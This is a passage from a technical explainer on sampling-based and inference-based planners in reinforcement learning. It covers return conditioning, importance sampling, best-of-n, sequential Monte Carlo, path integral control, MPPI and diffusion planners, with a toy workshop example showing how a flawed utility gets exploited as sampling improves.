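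Planners that generate whole trajectories and search among them have the same problem. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) tested one such planner, Trajectory Transformer, along with Decision Transformer, on a simulated driving task in which the agent's car follows another. Half the time the car in front brakes hard at the last moment, and the agent can't tell beforehand whether it will. The agent earns reward for distance travelled and loses 100 points for a crash.

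| Planner | Average return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, asked for the highest recorded return | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, asked for the best recorded driver's average | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, target tuned by hand | 73.4 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, default search | 58.8 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, more aggressive search | 67.3 | 92% |
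| Plain imitation of the records | 58.0 | 100% |
| Villaflor and colleagues' planner | 78.5 | 100% |
| Best recorded driver | 78.6 | 100% |

When asked for the highest return, Decision Transformer crashed every time the other car braked. Trajectory Transformer was safe as long as its search stayed close to the recorded driving. With a more aggressive search, it sometimes crashed after picking a trajectory in which both cars kept going at full speed.

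Villaflor and colleagues train one network to propose the agent's behaviour and another to predict the world's responses. Their planner compares up to 16 behaviours against up to 16 responses each, and chooses the behaviour with the best worst case. This removes the optimism and goes further than Levine's approach, which averages over chance. A worst-case planner would choose one certain diamond over a boulder with a 99% chance of yielding ten.

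The differences were much smaller in a realistic driving simulator with dense traffic. Decision Transformer, conditioned on the highest return, completed 92% of routes and Trajectory Transformer completed 89%, compared with 95% for plain imitation and 96% for the worst-case planner. A cautious method that learns action values did best, at 99%. Results varied by several points between training runs, so the ranking of the closest methods is not reliable.

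Diffusion planners may have the same problem. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026) describes the usual procedure as generating many candidate trajectories and executing the first action of the highest-scoring one. If some candidates include lucky outcomes and score higher for them, generating more candidates makes the planner gamble more. In the workshop, a planner that drew 100 trajectories from the base distribution and kept the best would split the boulder 39% of the time, compared with 99% for one that drew 1,000.

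*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) explains why a KL penalty alone doesn't remove the effect of luck. The penalty limits how much information a planner's target can contain about the future, but it doesn't distinguish the agent's future actions from chance events in the environment. A penalty strong enough to exclude information about chance events therefore also removes useful information about actions. The paper's method summarises each recorded trajectory in a code and trains the code to carry no information about rewards or next states beyond what the history and current action provide. To act, it draws many codes, estimates the average return for each and uses the one with the highest estimate.

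Yang and colleagues tested their method on slot machines like the pair above, using 1,000 recorded plays. Return conditioning did not favour either machine at any setting, while the new method came close to the best possible score. In FrozenLake, a grid game where the agent often slips sideways, the two methods did about equally well when the records came from fairly good play, but the new method outperformed return conditioning as the recorded play got worse. Yang and colleagues also criticise ESPER because it ignores randomness in the rewards and can blend two very different behaviours that have the same average return.

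### Active inference

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, also treats action as inference, but it has no separate utility function. An agent's preferences are part of its predictive model, as expectations about what it will observe. In *Scaling Active Inference*, Tschantz, Baltieri and colleagues give the example of a body that expects its blood to be at 37 degrees and acts to make that expectation come true.

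*On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) compares the two approaches. Control as inference keeps an accurate model of the world and adds a separate success signal, whereas active inference deliberately biases the model to predict that the agent will get what it prefers. The boundary is not sharp, and *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) derives an equivalent of active inference from control theory.

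A model biased towards good outcomes may lead the agent to count on lucky chance events, such as a boulder splitting, depending on how the preferences enter the calculation. In the standard version, the agent weights each plan by the exponential of a score with two parts. The first is the average log probability that the biased model gives to the plan's predicted observations. If the model gives observations probability proportional to exp(U), this average is the plan's expected utility plus a constant, so the averaging happens inside the exponential, as in Levine's remedy. The second part is the information the agent expects to gain about the state of the world.

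In the workshop, the first part alone would give the boulder its 29%. Splitting the boulder also reveals whether it holds diamonds, which is worth 0.056 nats and raises the figure to 30%. The bonus for information is much smaller than the bonus for variance because it depends only on how uncertain the outcome is, so raising the prize from ten diamonds to a thousand would not change it.

*Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses another version of active inference, which multiplies the probability of each future by a factor that reflects how strongly the agent prefers the observations in that future, and then infers the actions. If that factor is exp(U) and the inference is exact, the probability of an action is again proportional to p₀(a)·E[exp(U) | a], and the agent splits the boulder 98.8% of the time.

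## How the samples are drawn

In the LessWrong thread that introduced ThermodynamicBot, another commenter objected that no agent could work this way. To draw a trajectory with probability proportional to exp(U/T), the commenter argued, the agent would need the total Z, which includes the utility of every other trajectory, so it would have to evaluate every possible future before it could sample one.

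The commenter who proposed the bot replied that this is a finite calculation in which one scores every trajectory, adds up the exponentials and divides. The commenter conceded that it is hopeless at realistic sizes. Ten options at each of 30 steps give 10³⁰ trajectories.

Most practical samplers never compute the normalising constant Z exactly. Z cancels when two trajectories are compared, so a sampler can draw a limited number, score only those and weigh them against each other. This answers the objection as stated, but not the objector's weaker point that a sampler that favours the good trajectories it has drawn won't necessarily favour a better one it has never drawn.

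### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws n trajectories from a distribution q that is easy to sample, called the proposal. It gives each one a weight, then divides by the total so that the weights sum to one:

$$w_i = \frac{p_0(h_i)\,\exp(U(h_i)/T)}{q(h_i)}, \qquad W_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j}$$

The planner picks one of the n trajectories at random, with probabilities W_i, and carries out its actions. Dividing by q corrects for trajectories that the proposal draws too often or too rarely. If the proposal is the base distribution, p₀ and q cancel and the weight is exp(U/T). For finite n, the chosen trajectory follows the weighted distribution only approximately, but its distribution approaches the weighted one as n grows.

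The workshop idles on 90% of days, makes diamonds on 9.9% and makes fakes on 0.1%, with scores of 0, 5 and 12. At T = 1, the exact weighted distribution gives fakes a probability of 91%. Suppose the planner draws 100 trajectories from the base and gets 90 idle days, 10 diamond days and no fakes. Each idle day has a weight of 1 and each diamond day a weight of 148, so the planner makes diamonds with probability 94%.

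That sample is typical, because the chance that 100 base draws include no fakes is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. The table gives the planner's behaviour at T = 1, averaged over many decisions with a fresh sample for each.

| Base samples per decision | Chance of drawing no fakes | Does nothing | Makes diamonds | Makes fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 90% | 6% | 85% | 9% |
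| 1,000 | 37% | 2% | 39% | 59% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.6% | 9% | 90% |
| Exact distribution | – | 0.5% | 8% | 91% |

A weak sampler can therefore look much safer than the distribution it approximates. If the workshop's owner tested the 100-sample planner for ten days, he or she would have a 37% chance of seeing no fakes. Moving the same program to a faster computer that draws 10,000 samples would then fill the workshop with glass, even though nobody had changed the utility function, the temperature or the base distribution.

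A different proposal distribution can have the same effect as a faster computer. If q gives each of the three outcomes a one-third chance, 100 samples are practically certain to include fakes, and the weighting then correctly gives the fakes about 91% of the total weight. Engineers work hard to find such proposals because they reduce the computation needed for planning when the utility function is accurate. With the inaccurate utility function here, they only make the planner better at finding fakes.

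### How many samples are enough

The usual check on an importance sampler is its effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals n, the number of samples, when all the weights are the same, and is close to 1 when a single sample has nearly all the weight. A low value means the planner's choice depends on very few samples.

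The effective sample size can't reveal that a trajectory is missing from the sample. For the 100 draws with 10 diamond days and no fakes, it is about 11, which looks tolerable. If a day of fakes replaces one idle day, it drops to 1.02. The effective sample size is therefore higher in the sample that misses 91% of the weighted distribution. In the long run, the workshop needs about 830 base samples for each effective one.

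Finding a trajectory typical of the weighted distribution takes roughly exp(KL) samples from the base distribution. KL divergence is the average log ratio of the two distributions' probabilities, so such a trajectory is about exp(KL) times less likely under the base. In the workshop at T = 1, the divergence is 6.18 nats, so the rule gives about 480 samples.

This rule gives only an order-of-magnitude estimate. With 480 draws, the planner still misses the fakes 62% of the time, and it needs about 4,600 draws to find them with 99% probability. The estimate can also be far too low when a rare trajectory holds a modest share of the weight. At T = 2, the divergence is only 1.25 nats, so the rule gives three or four samples, but the fakes hold 16% of that distribution and appear in only one base draw per thousand.

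Long plans are difficult because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the divergence. If the agent plans five separate workshop days at once and utility adds up over the days, the divergences also add up, to 30.9 nats. Under the rule, the agent then needs about 26 trillion samples.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n is a simpler way to use a batch of samples. It draws n trajectories from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest score, which amounts to argmax planning over a random subset of trajectories. It has no temperature, and only the ranking of the scores affects the choice.

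Its KL divergence from the base has a neat upper bound. Give each trajectory a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the base distribution that scores lower. If no two trajectories tie, the rank of a single base draw is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The best of n draws has a rank below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the density of the winner's rank is nuⁿ⁻¹. The divergence from the base is then

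$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Ties can only lower the divergence. In the workshop, best-of-100 makes diamonds 90.5% of the time and fakes 9.5% of the time. The divergence is 2.44 nats, below the bound of 3.62.

The ThermodynamicBot proposal estimates that keeping the best of 10,000 trajectories supplies about 14 bits of optimisation, roughly the base-2 logarithm of 10,000. The bound is lower, at 8.21 nats, or 11.8 bits. It grows with the logarithm of n, so each further nat requires about 2.7 times as many samples. A best-of-n planner therefore needs at least about 1,300 draws to move the workshop's full 6.18 nats from the base.

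### Reweighting partial trajectories

Sequential Monte Carlo avoids the 26 trillion samples by not waiting until the end of a trajectory to weight it. It works on a batch of partial trajectories, called particles:

1. Extend every particle by one step, using the base distribution.
2. Weight each particle by the exponential of the utility it has just gained, divided by T.
3. Resample: draw a new batch from the old one, with replacement, in proportion to the weights. Particles with high weights get copied and particles with low weights tend to vanish.
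4. Reset all the weights to be equal and return to the first step.

For the five-day plan, 10,000 particles are enough to find the fakes on the first day, and the same batch can find them again on each later day, so the sampler simulates 50,000 days in all.

This works well because the workshop's utility arrives daily. If it arrives only at the end, the early weights are all equal and resampling achieves nothing. The usual remedy is to give partial trajectories provisional credit and subtract it later. If the workshop's day is split, as before, into starting the machines and choosing what to make, the planner might credit any particle with 5 points once its machines are running, because running machines usually make diamonds. Out of 100 particles, about 10 start the machines, and resampling at T = 1 turns these into about 94. Each of the 94 then has a 1% chance of making fakes, so at least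 one particle makes fakes in about 61% of decisions, compared with 10% for plain importance sampling with the same number of draws.

The final weights remove the provisional credit. If the batch holds 6 idle days, 93 diamond days and 1 fake-diamond day, each idle or diamond day weighs 1 and the fake-diamond day weighs exp(12 − 5), or 1,097. The fake-diamond day therefore gets 92% of the total weight, close to the exact figure. The designer chose the 5 points with only diamonds in mind, but the credit also made the sampler more likely to draw a fake-diamond day, because both kinds of day begin the same way.

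In a long plan, every surviving particle may descend from the same early ancestor after many rounds of resampling. The agent's next action, the only one it is about to carry out, then depends on a single draw. Resampling also copies particles that benefited from chance events, so it reproduces the optimism of the boulder example.

### Exact sampling on a tree

Sometimes no approximation is necessary. A factor graph is a diagram of a probability distribution written as a product of factors, which are functions that each involve only a few variables. If each state of the world depends only on the one before, the graph is a chain. The ThermodynamicBot commenter suggested building the world model as a factor graph, adding factors for exp(U/T), and running belief propagation, which is exact when the graph has no loops.

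Belief propagation starts at the end of the trajectory and passes summaries, called messages, back towards the beginning. In the two-step workshop at T = 1, it first sums over what the machines might make once they are running:

$$0.99 \times e^{5} + 0.01 \times e^{12} \approx 1{,}774$$

For an idle workshop the sum is 1. The algorithm multiplies these messages by the base probabilities of the first choice, 0.1 and 0.9, to get 177.4 and 0.9. Their total is Z, about 178.3, so the planner starts the machines with probability 99.5%. Once they are running, it makes fakes with probability 0.01 × e¹² / 1,774, or 92%. Together these give a 91% probability of starting the machines and making fakes, exactly as in the weighted distribution. The logarithm of the message for running machines, 7.48, is the certainty equivalent of having them running.

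By reusing sums, belief propagation needs only about 3,000 multiplications for 30 steps with ten possible states each, instead of a pass over 10³⁰ trajectories. It also finds every adversarial input that full enumeration would find, as the commenter acknowledged.

The utility function must also break into small factors, as a count of each day's diamonds does. A neural network that scores the whole month at once is a single factor that depends on every variable, so the chain structure is lost. Engineers often run belief propagation on graphs with loops anyway, but then it isn't generally guaranteed to give a correct answer.

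### Training a network to produce the samples

The commenter also suggested training a neural network to output weighted samples directly. The heavy computation happens during training, and at decision time the network produces a trajectory in one pass.

The network can be trained by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, as developers do with language models, since the weighted distribution is the optimum of that objective. It can also be trained to imitate trajectories drawn by importance sampling, in proportion to their weights. Reinforcement learning only lightly penalizes the network for missing part of the weighted distribution, so the network may end up repeating one kind of trajectory. Imitation penalizes any omission heavily, so a network too simple to fit the distribution will also produce trajectories that have little weight.

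Training also makes the sampler more likely to draw fakes. A planner that starts afresh with 100 draws per decision has a 90% chance of drawing no fakes in a given decision. A network that begins as a copy of the base and trains on a million of its own samples will draw about a thousand fakes even before it learns to favour them. Each fake it draws makes another more likely. Once training ends, the network can produce fakes on its first draw.

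### Path integral control

The methods so far treat a trajectory as a list of discrete choices. A robot's steering and throttle vary continuously, and noise disturbs them at every moment. Kappen showed how to plan by sampling in this setting. He considered systems that move according to

$$dx = \big(f(x) + G(x)u\big)\,dt + B(x)\,dw$$

Here f is how the state x changes if left alone, G is how the command u pushes it, and dw is random noise scaled by B. The controller pays a cost for the states it passes through and a further ½uᵀRu for its effort, where the matrix R sets the price of each command. (Control engineers minimise cost, which is utility with the sign reversed.)

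In general, the best controller for such a system comes from a nonlinear partial differential equation, which computers can solve directly only when x has very few dimensions. Kappen's method requires one condition, BBᵀ = λGR⁻¹Gᵀ, where λ is a positive number. It means that noise acts only in directions in which the controller can also push, and that pushing is cheap where noise is strong. An exponential change of variables then makes the equation linear, with the solution

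$$V(x) = -\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{0}\big[\exp(-S/\lambda)\big]$$

V is the lowest expected cost from state x, including effort, and S is the total state cost of a trajectory. The average is over trajectories of the uncontrolled system, where u = 0. The formula has the same form as −T log Z, with λ as the temperature and the uncontrolled system as the base distribution. The name "path integral" refers to the average over all paths. To estimate this average, a computer simulates the uncontrolled system many times and averages exp(−S/λ) over the runs.

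Todorov worked out a version for discrete states. The controller sets the probabilities of the next state directly and pays λ times the KL divergence from what would have happened without it. The exponentiated value z = exp(−V/λ) then obeys a linear equation,

$$z(s) = \exp(-c(s)/\lambda)\sum_{s'} p_0(s' \mid s)\,z(s')$$

where c(s) is the cost of state s. These z values are the backward messages of belief propagation under another name.

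Weighting whole trajectories, including their chance outcomes, made the planner gamble on the boulder. The condition on the noise makes this weighting valid here, because the controller can deliberately produce any effect that the noise could produce by chance, and the KL penalty equals the penalty on control effort.

### Driving a car by weighted averages

Model predictive path integral control, or MPPI, turns this theory into a controller that replans many times a second. Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, derive a version of it and use it to drive a car. They assume that the planner sets a target for each command and that the motors hit it with a bell-shaped error. The planner can't sample directly from the weighted distribution over command sequences, so it looks for the single sequence of targets whose noisy results come closest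 to it. That sequence turns out to be the average command under the weighted distribution, and importance sampling can estimate an average. Each cycle runs as follows:

1. Estimate the car's current state.
2. Take the current plan, a sequence of steering and throttle commands, and make many perturbed copies of it by adding random noise to every command.
3. Roll out each copy: run it through the world model and add up its cost S_k.
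4. Weight each copy by exp(−(S_k − ρ)/λ), where ρ is the lowest cost in the batch, and normalise the weights.
5. Add the weighted average of the perturbations to the plan, and smooth the result to prevent jerky commands.
6. Send the first command to the motors, shift the remaining commands forward by one step, and start again.

If three perturbations turn the wheel by +1, 0 and −1 units and have costs of 2, 3 and 6, then at λ = 1 their normalised weights are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, so the planner adds 0.71 units of steering. Subtracting ρ doesn't change the normalised weights, but it stops the computer from rounding all the weights to zero when costs are high.

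The perturbed copies surround the current plan rather than the base, so the p₀/q correction from importance sampling applies. It adds a term to each copy's cost that favours moving back towards the base. Williams and colleagues found that with an uncontrolled base, lowering λ also reduced the penalty on control effort, and that when too few samples kept any weight, the plan swung between solutions without settling. They let the base sit anywhere between zero commands and the current plan, so that λ and the control penalty can be set separately. If the base is the current plan, the planner penalises only departures from its last plan. The base then moves with the plan, as it did for the workshop planner that kept revising its self-prediction, and no longer ties the car to uncontrolled behaviour.

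Reusing the last plan keeps the number of samples manageable. In one example, Williams and colleagues draw 1,200 trajectories, each 2.5 seconds long, 40 times a second. This takes 4.8 million runs of the vehicle model every second, which they do on a graphics processor. By the exponential rule, 1,200 samples are enough for a move of about 7 nats (log 1,200) from where the samples are centred. A new plan for hard driving might be much further than that from zero commands, but it is usually close to the plan made a fortieth of a second earlier. After a violent knock, though, every perturbation of the old plan may be hopeless, so the controller keeps just under 1% of its samples centred on zero commands to let it start over.

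In tests, the controller drove a one-fifth-scale car aggressively around a dirt track for more than 1,700 laps, covering over 100 kilometres. The method doesn't need derivatives, so the cost function could jump abruptly at the edge of the track, which many other optimisers can't handle. The tests are good evidence that exponential weighting is fast enough for a real machine with complicated dynamics. They provide little evidence about the effects of faulty scores, since the quality of a lap is easy to specify and check.

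Later versions extend the method to other machines. The 2025 tutorial and survey *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* cites one that guides driverless vehicles through unknown, cluttered surroundings. It also cites work on sampling-based control that uses parallel physics simulations.

MPPI carries out the weighted average of its sampled trajectories, which can be worse than every one of them. If a tree stands in the road and the samples that pass it on the left weigh as much as those that pass on the right, the average hits the tree. Chance imbalances between the samples may shift the plan to one side as the car approaches, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. The problem arises because Williams and colleagues minimise the KL divergence of the weighted distribution from the plan's, which forces one bell curve to cover both routes. Minimising the divergence in the other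 direction would let the plan settle on one side, but they rejected this because it gives a harder optimisation problem, with step sizes that are difficult to tune while driving.

The width of the noise is also a compromise. Pan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Based Diffusion for Trajectory Optimization*, point out that wide noise can bias a one-round weighted average by blurring the differences between plans, while narrow noise can leave it stuck near a mediocre plan. Their sampler begins with wide noise and narrows it over many rounds of denoising.

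## Diffusion models as planners

Pan and colleagues' sampler, which uses many rounds of denoising, adapts an idea from image generation. A diffusion model is a neural network that learns from examples and produces new ones by starting with random noise and removing it a little at a time. When trained on recorded trajectories, the model provides a base distribution that a planner can sample directly. Pushing the samples towards higher utility in each round moves them towards the utility-weighted distribution.

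### From noise to a trajectory

Let h₀ be a recorded trajectory, written as a list of numbers such as positions, speeds and motor commands. Training starts by damaging it:

$$h_i = \sqrt{\alpha_i}\,h_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_i}\;\varepsilon$$

The noise ε is a list of random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The number α_i falls from nearly 1 at the first noise step to nearly 0 at the last, step N. At α_i = 0.01, the damaged trajectory is 0.1 times the original plus 0.995 times the noise, so very little of the original is left.

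A network ε_θ receives h_i and the step number i, and guesses the noise. Training minimises its average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(h_i, i)\|^2\,\big]$$

To generate a new trajectory, the program starts from pure noise, h_N. At each step, the network estimates the noise and the program removes a small part of it. The program also adds a little fresh noise, so that repeated runs give different trajectories. Removing all the noise at once would fail, because pure noise could have come from any trajectory. The network's best guess at the original would be an average of them all, which may be an impossible trajectory. Small steps let the program settle gradually on one trajectory.

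The network's guess also supplies the score, which is the gradient of the log probability. A gradient lists how fast a quantity changes with each number it depends on, so the score points towards more probable trajectories. For a single number x that follows a bell curve with mean m and variance v, the score is (m − x)/v, which pulls x back towards the mean. A network that minimises squared error learns to predict the average noise given what it sees, and for bell-shaped noise this average is the score in disguise:

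$$\nabla \log p_i(h_i) = -\frac{\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon \mid h_i]}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_i}}$$

Here p_i is the distribution of trajectories after i steps of noise.

### Adding utility to the score

The log of the weighted distribution is log p₀(h) + U(h)/T − log Z. Since Z is the same for every trajectory, it has no gradient and drops out:

$$\nabla \log p^*(h) = \nabla \log p_0(h) + \frac{\nabla U(h)}{T}$$

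Suppose a trajectory is just the pressure setting of the diamond press, and the base distribution is a bell curve with mean 5 and variance 4. At a setting of 7, the base score is −0.5. If each unit of pressure adds 1 point of utility and T = 2, the utility term is +0.5 at every setting, so the two terms cancel at 7. The weighted distribution is the same bell curve with its mean moved to 7.

The formula applies to clean trajectories, but the sampler works mostly on noisy ones. Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, derive what it needs there. They add noise to the weighted distribution and use Bayes' rule to rearrange the result. With the temperature written in, this gives

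$$p^*_i(h_i) = \frac{p_i(h_i)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(U(h_0)/T) \mid h_i\big]}{Z}$$

The average is over all the clean trajectories h₀ that could have turned into h_i. Taking logs and gradients,

$$\nabla \log p^*_i(h_i) = \nabla \log p_i(h_i) + \nabla \log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(U(h_0)/T) \mid h_i\big]$$

(Lee and Choi print a minus sign before the last term, but their derivation gives a plus.) The last term is the exact guidance that the sampler has to add at each step. Apart from a factor of T, the quantity inside the gradient is again a certainty equivalent, this time over all the trajectories that the noisy one might still become.

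Computing it exactly would require averaging over every compatible clean trajectory at every step. The usual shortcut is to train a second network, again by minimising squared error, to predict utility from a noisy trajectory, and to follow that network's gradient. This network learns the plain average, E[U | h_i].

The plain average is never above the certainty equivalent, but only the gradient affects the sampler, so a constant gap between the two does no harm. In the pressure example, the gap is the same for every h_i, so the shortcut gives exactly the right gradient. The gradient is wrong when the gap changes from one noisy trajectory to another. For example, a half-denoised day in the workshop might become a diamond day (5 points) with probability 99% and a day of fakes (12 points) with probability 1%. At T = 1, the certainty equivalent is 7.48 and the average is 5.07. Raising the chance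 of fakes to 2% adds 0.65 to the certainty equivalent but only 0.07 to the average, so the shortcut pushes towards fakes about nine times too weakly. When the chance of fakes is already 50%, one more percentage point adds 0.02 to the certainty equivalent and 0.07 to the average, so the shortcut pushes too strongly.

Fakes are rare in the workshop's base distribution, so the guide's early pushes would be too weak, and the sampler would probably make fewer fakes than the 91% that exact sampling would give. As with the planner that drew only 100 samples, this protection would be accidental, and a better guide would remove it.

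Lee and Choi also prove a lower bound on the error. They state that whenever utility isn't constant, the two gradients differ by at least c√d/√(1 − α_i) at some noisy trajectory, where d is how many numbers make up the trajectory and c is a positive constant that doesn't depend on d. Longer plans and more complicated robots would then have larger errors. The result is too general as stated, because utility varies in the pressure example and the error there is zero. The bound also concerns one badly chosen trajectory, so it doesn't show how large the error usually is.

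Engineers usually multiply the guide's gradient by a hand-tuned number called the guidance scale. On a clean trajectory, this has the same effect as changing 1/T. The effects differ on a noisy trajectory, because lowering the temperature T makes exact guidance depend more on the best outcomes still possible, while a scaled-up average still weights every outcome by its probability.

Another method, classifier-free guidance, avoids the second network. The designers train the diffusion model on trajectories labelled with their returns and hide the label part of the time, so that one network learns to denoise both with and without it. The planner then asks for a high return and combines the two predictions:

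$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\theta(h_i, \varnothing) + \omega\,\big[\varepsilon_\theta(h_i, y) - \varepsilon_\theta(h_i, \varnothing)\big]$$

Here y is the requested return, ∅ is a hidden label and ω is the guidance scale. At ω = 1 the formula reduces to the labelled prediction, and a perfect network would sample exactly from the recorded trajectories with return y. This is return conditioning and, like Decision Transformer, it can favour actions that led to a high return only by luck. Larger values of ω exaggerate the label's effect, and the sampling is no longer exact.

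### Diffuser

Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, turned this mathematics into a planner called Diffuser. It stores a plan as an array with one column per time step, each containing a state and an action. Janner and colleagues had the network denoise every column at once because the right action now may depend on a goal at the end of the plan, which a model that fills in steps in order has not yet reached.

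Each layer of the network uses only neighbouring time steps, so a single round of denoising can make a plan consistent only locally. Over many rounds, the corrections spread along the whole plan. Working locally also lets Diffuser join pieces of different recordings. After training only on straight paths, it produced V-shaped paths by switching from one line to another where they crossed.

To choose an action, Diffuser works as follows:

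1. Fill the array with random noise.
2. Use the network to compute μ, the mean of the next, slightly less noisy array.
3. Shift μ by ωΣ∇J(μ), where J is the guide network's prediction of total reward and Σ is the variance of the noise at this step.
4. Add noise with variance Σ.
5. Overwrite the first state in the array with the agent's actual state, and return to step 2 until the denoising is complete.
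6. Carry out the first action, observe the new state and start again.

Goals work the same way as step 5. To make a plan end at a certain place, the program writes that place into the last column after every round, and the network fills in the columns between. Image editors use the same technique, called inpainting, to fill in missing parts of a picture. This technique is another approximation, since exact conditioning would also push the rest of the noisy plan towards arrangements that can reach the goal.

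Janner and colleagues tested Diffuser on mazes, block stacking and simulated walking robots. The maze and walking tests come from D4RL, a public set of recorded trajectories and tasks. The table gives average scores, where 100 means matching a reference expert in the mazes or building a perfect stack in the block task.

| Test | Diffuser | Comparison methods |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, fixed goal | 119.5 | Implicit Q-learning 47.0, path integral control 16.2 |
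| Maze, new goal each time | 129.4 | Implicit Q-learning 16.9, path integral control 21.5 |
| Block stacking | 54.4 | Conservative Q-learning 8.1 |
| Walking robots | 77.5 | Trajectory Transformer 78.9, conservative Q-learning 77.6 |

Implicit Q-learning, like conservative Q-learning, learns the value of actions from the records. In the mazes, the agent earns a reward only at the goal, which can be hundreds of steps away. The path integral controller did badly there even though it had the true dynamics. If none of its random perturbations reaches the goal, they all get the same weight and the controller learns nothing from them. Diffuser's advantage disappears on the walking tasks, where the agent earns rewards at every step.

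One trained model handled all three versions of the block task, with only the guide changed. In another test, Janner and colleagues used Diffuser purely as a world model and used conventional planners, including path integral control, to choose the actions, which did no better than random. They conclude that Diffuser's success comes from training the model and planner together, not from more accurate prediction.

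Diffuser's guide acts on the predicted states as well as the actions. In the boulder example, the guide could raise a plan's score by adding ten diamonds to the predicted states, even though the boulder is probably empty. Only the denoising network keeps the states realistic, and a strong guide can outweigh it.

### Plans that cannot happen

In the mazes, some of Diffuser's plans pass through walls. Lee and Choi blame inexact guidance, which moves the half-denoised plan away from those the network was trained on. That can't be the whole explanation, because their wall test gave the planner only a start and a goal, which Diffuser handles by inpainting, without a reward guide.

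Local manifold projection corrects guided plans without further training. After each guided step, the program estimates the clean trajectory and finds the recorded trajectories most similar to it. It adds the current amount of noise to these neighbours and finds the few directions that explain 99% of the variation among them. It then removes any part of the plan that lies outside those directions.

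| Test | Without projection | With projection |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, fixed goal | 119.5 | 136.3 |
| Largest of these mazes, fixed goal | 123.0 | 151.9 |
| Walking robots | 77.5 | 82.8 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 13.3 | 34.2 |
| Same robot, two-level planner | 55.3 | 86.7 |

The two-level planner first chooses waypoints and then plans the movements between them. Without projection, some of its waypoints led through walls, and the lower level could not fix that. Projection also reduced the number of start and goal pairs for which any sampled plan crossed a wall. Such plans can still occur, because the permitted directions can include a blend of a route to the left of a wall and a route to the right. Projection also ties the planner more closely to its recordings, which helps only if they contain something close to a good plan.

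A plan can also be infeasible because its actions don't produce its states. Diffuser predicts both, but nothing forces them to agree. *Model-Based Diffusion Sampling for Predictive Control in Offline Decision Making* (Balim, Li and Du, 2025) addresses this with MPDiffuser, which combines two diffusion models. The planner denoises states and actions together, using classifier-free guidance to steer them toward a high return. The dynamics model denoises only the states, given the noisy actions. Each round applies the dynamics model and then the planner. A separate ranker can pick the best of several finished plans.

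The distribution that MPDiffuser aims for has a familiar form:

$$q^*(h) \;\propto\; p_{\text{plan}}(h)\;p_{\text{dyn}}(h)^{\lambda}$$

This is the weighted distribution with the planner as base, log p_dyn as utility and 1/λ as temperature. The utility is therefore how well the states follow from the actions. Balim and colleagues approximate the distribution's score by adding the two models' scores at each noise level, which is inexact for the same reason as ordinary guidance. In practice, adding the scores could be unstable, so they alternate between the models instead.

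Their clearest evidence comes from a small task where the agent must balance a pendulum upright without exceeding a speed limit. The table gives the success rate for each number of candidate plans the ranker chooses from.

| Candidate plans | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 62% | 89% | 91% | 88% | 74% | 66% |
| MPDiffuser | 69% | 84% | 93% | 93% | 92% | 91% |
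| SafeDiffuser | 49% | 62% | 47% | 42% | 46% | 45% |

More candidates help the planner at first, because some are better than others. Beyond eight, they increasingly include plans that look excellent only because the actions could never produce the predicted states, and the ranker picks those plans. MPDiffuser's performance hardly declines over the range tested. SafeDiffuser, an earlier method, forces the predicted states to obey the speed limit during denoising, but this helps little if the actions don't produce those states.

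D-MPC, another diffusion planner, also has a separate dynamics model, but according to Balim and colleagues it uses the model only to filter finished proposals. They trained D-MPC themselves and compared it with MPDiffuser on a simulated arm that has to move a block. With 1,000 expert demonstrations, MPDiffuser succeeded 75% of the time and D-MPC 60%, although their predicted states were about equally accurate. Balim and colleagues then trained both dynamics models on up to 10,000 additional trajectories of random movement. MPDiffuser's success rate rose to as much as 86%, while D-MPC's varied between 53% and 68% with no clear trend. A better dynamics model can only help D-MPC reject bad proposals, whereas in MPDiffuser it also improves the proposals themselves.

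A separate dynamics model also makes it easier to adapt to damage. When Balim and colleagues weakened one ankle of a simulated walking robot, MPDiffuser's score fell from 77.6 to 58.6, then rose to 66.4 after they retrained only the dynamics model on 100 new episodes. Diffuser's score fell from 79.6 to 25.9, and then to 6.8 after retraining, according to figures they take from the D-MPC paper. But MPDiffuser's planner alone also scored 58.6 with the weakened ankle, so the dynamics model improved the damaged robot's score only after retraining.

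### Rewards and goals beyond the plan

Diffuser's guide counts only the rewards inside the plan. If the plan is short, the guide ignores whatever comes after it, so a workshop that plans one day at a time would run the press until it broke. Foffano, Eriksson and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-Guided Diffusion for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replace reward with advantage, which is how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state:

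$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here Q and V are long-run values, so they include rewards beyond the end of the plan. The effect is easiest to see if nothing is left to chance and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. The advantage is then r + V(s′) − V(s), and over a plan of H steps most of the values cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} A(s_t,a_t) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t + V(s_{H+1}) - V(s_1)$$

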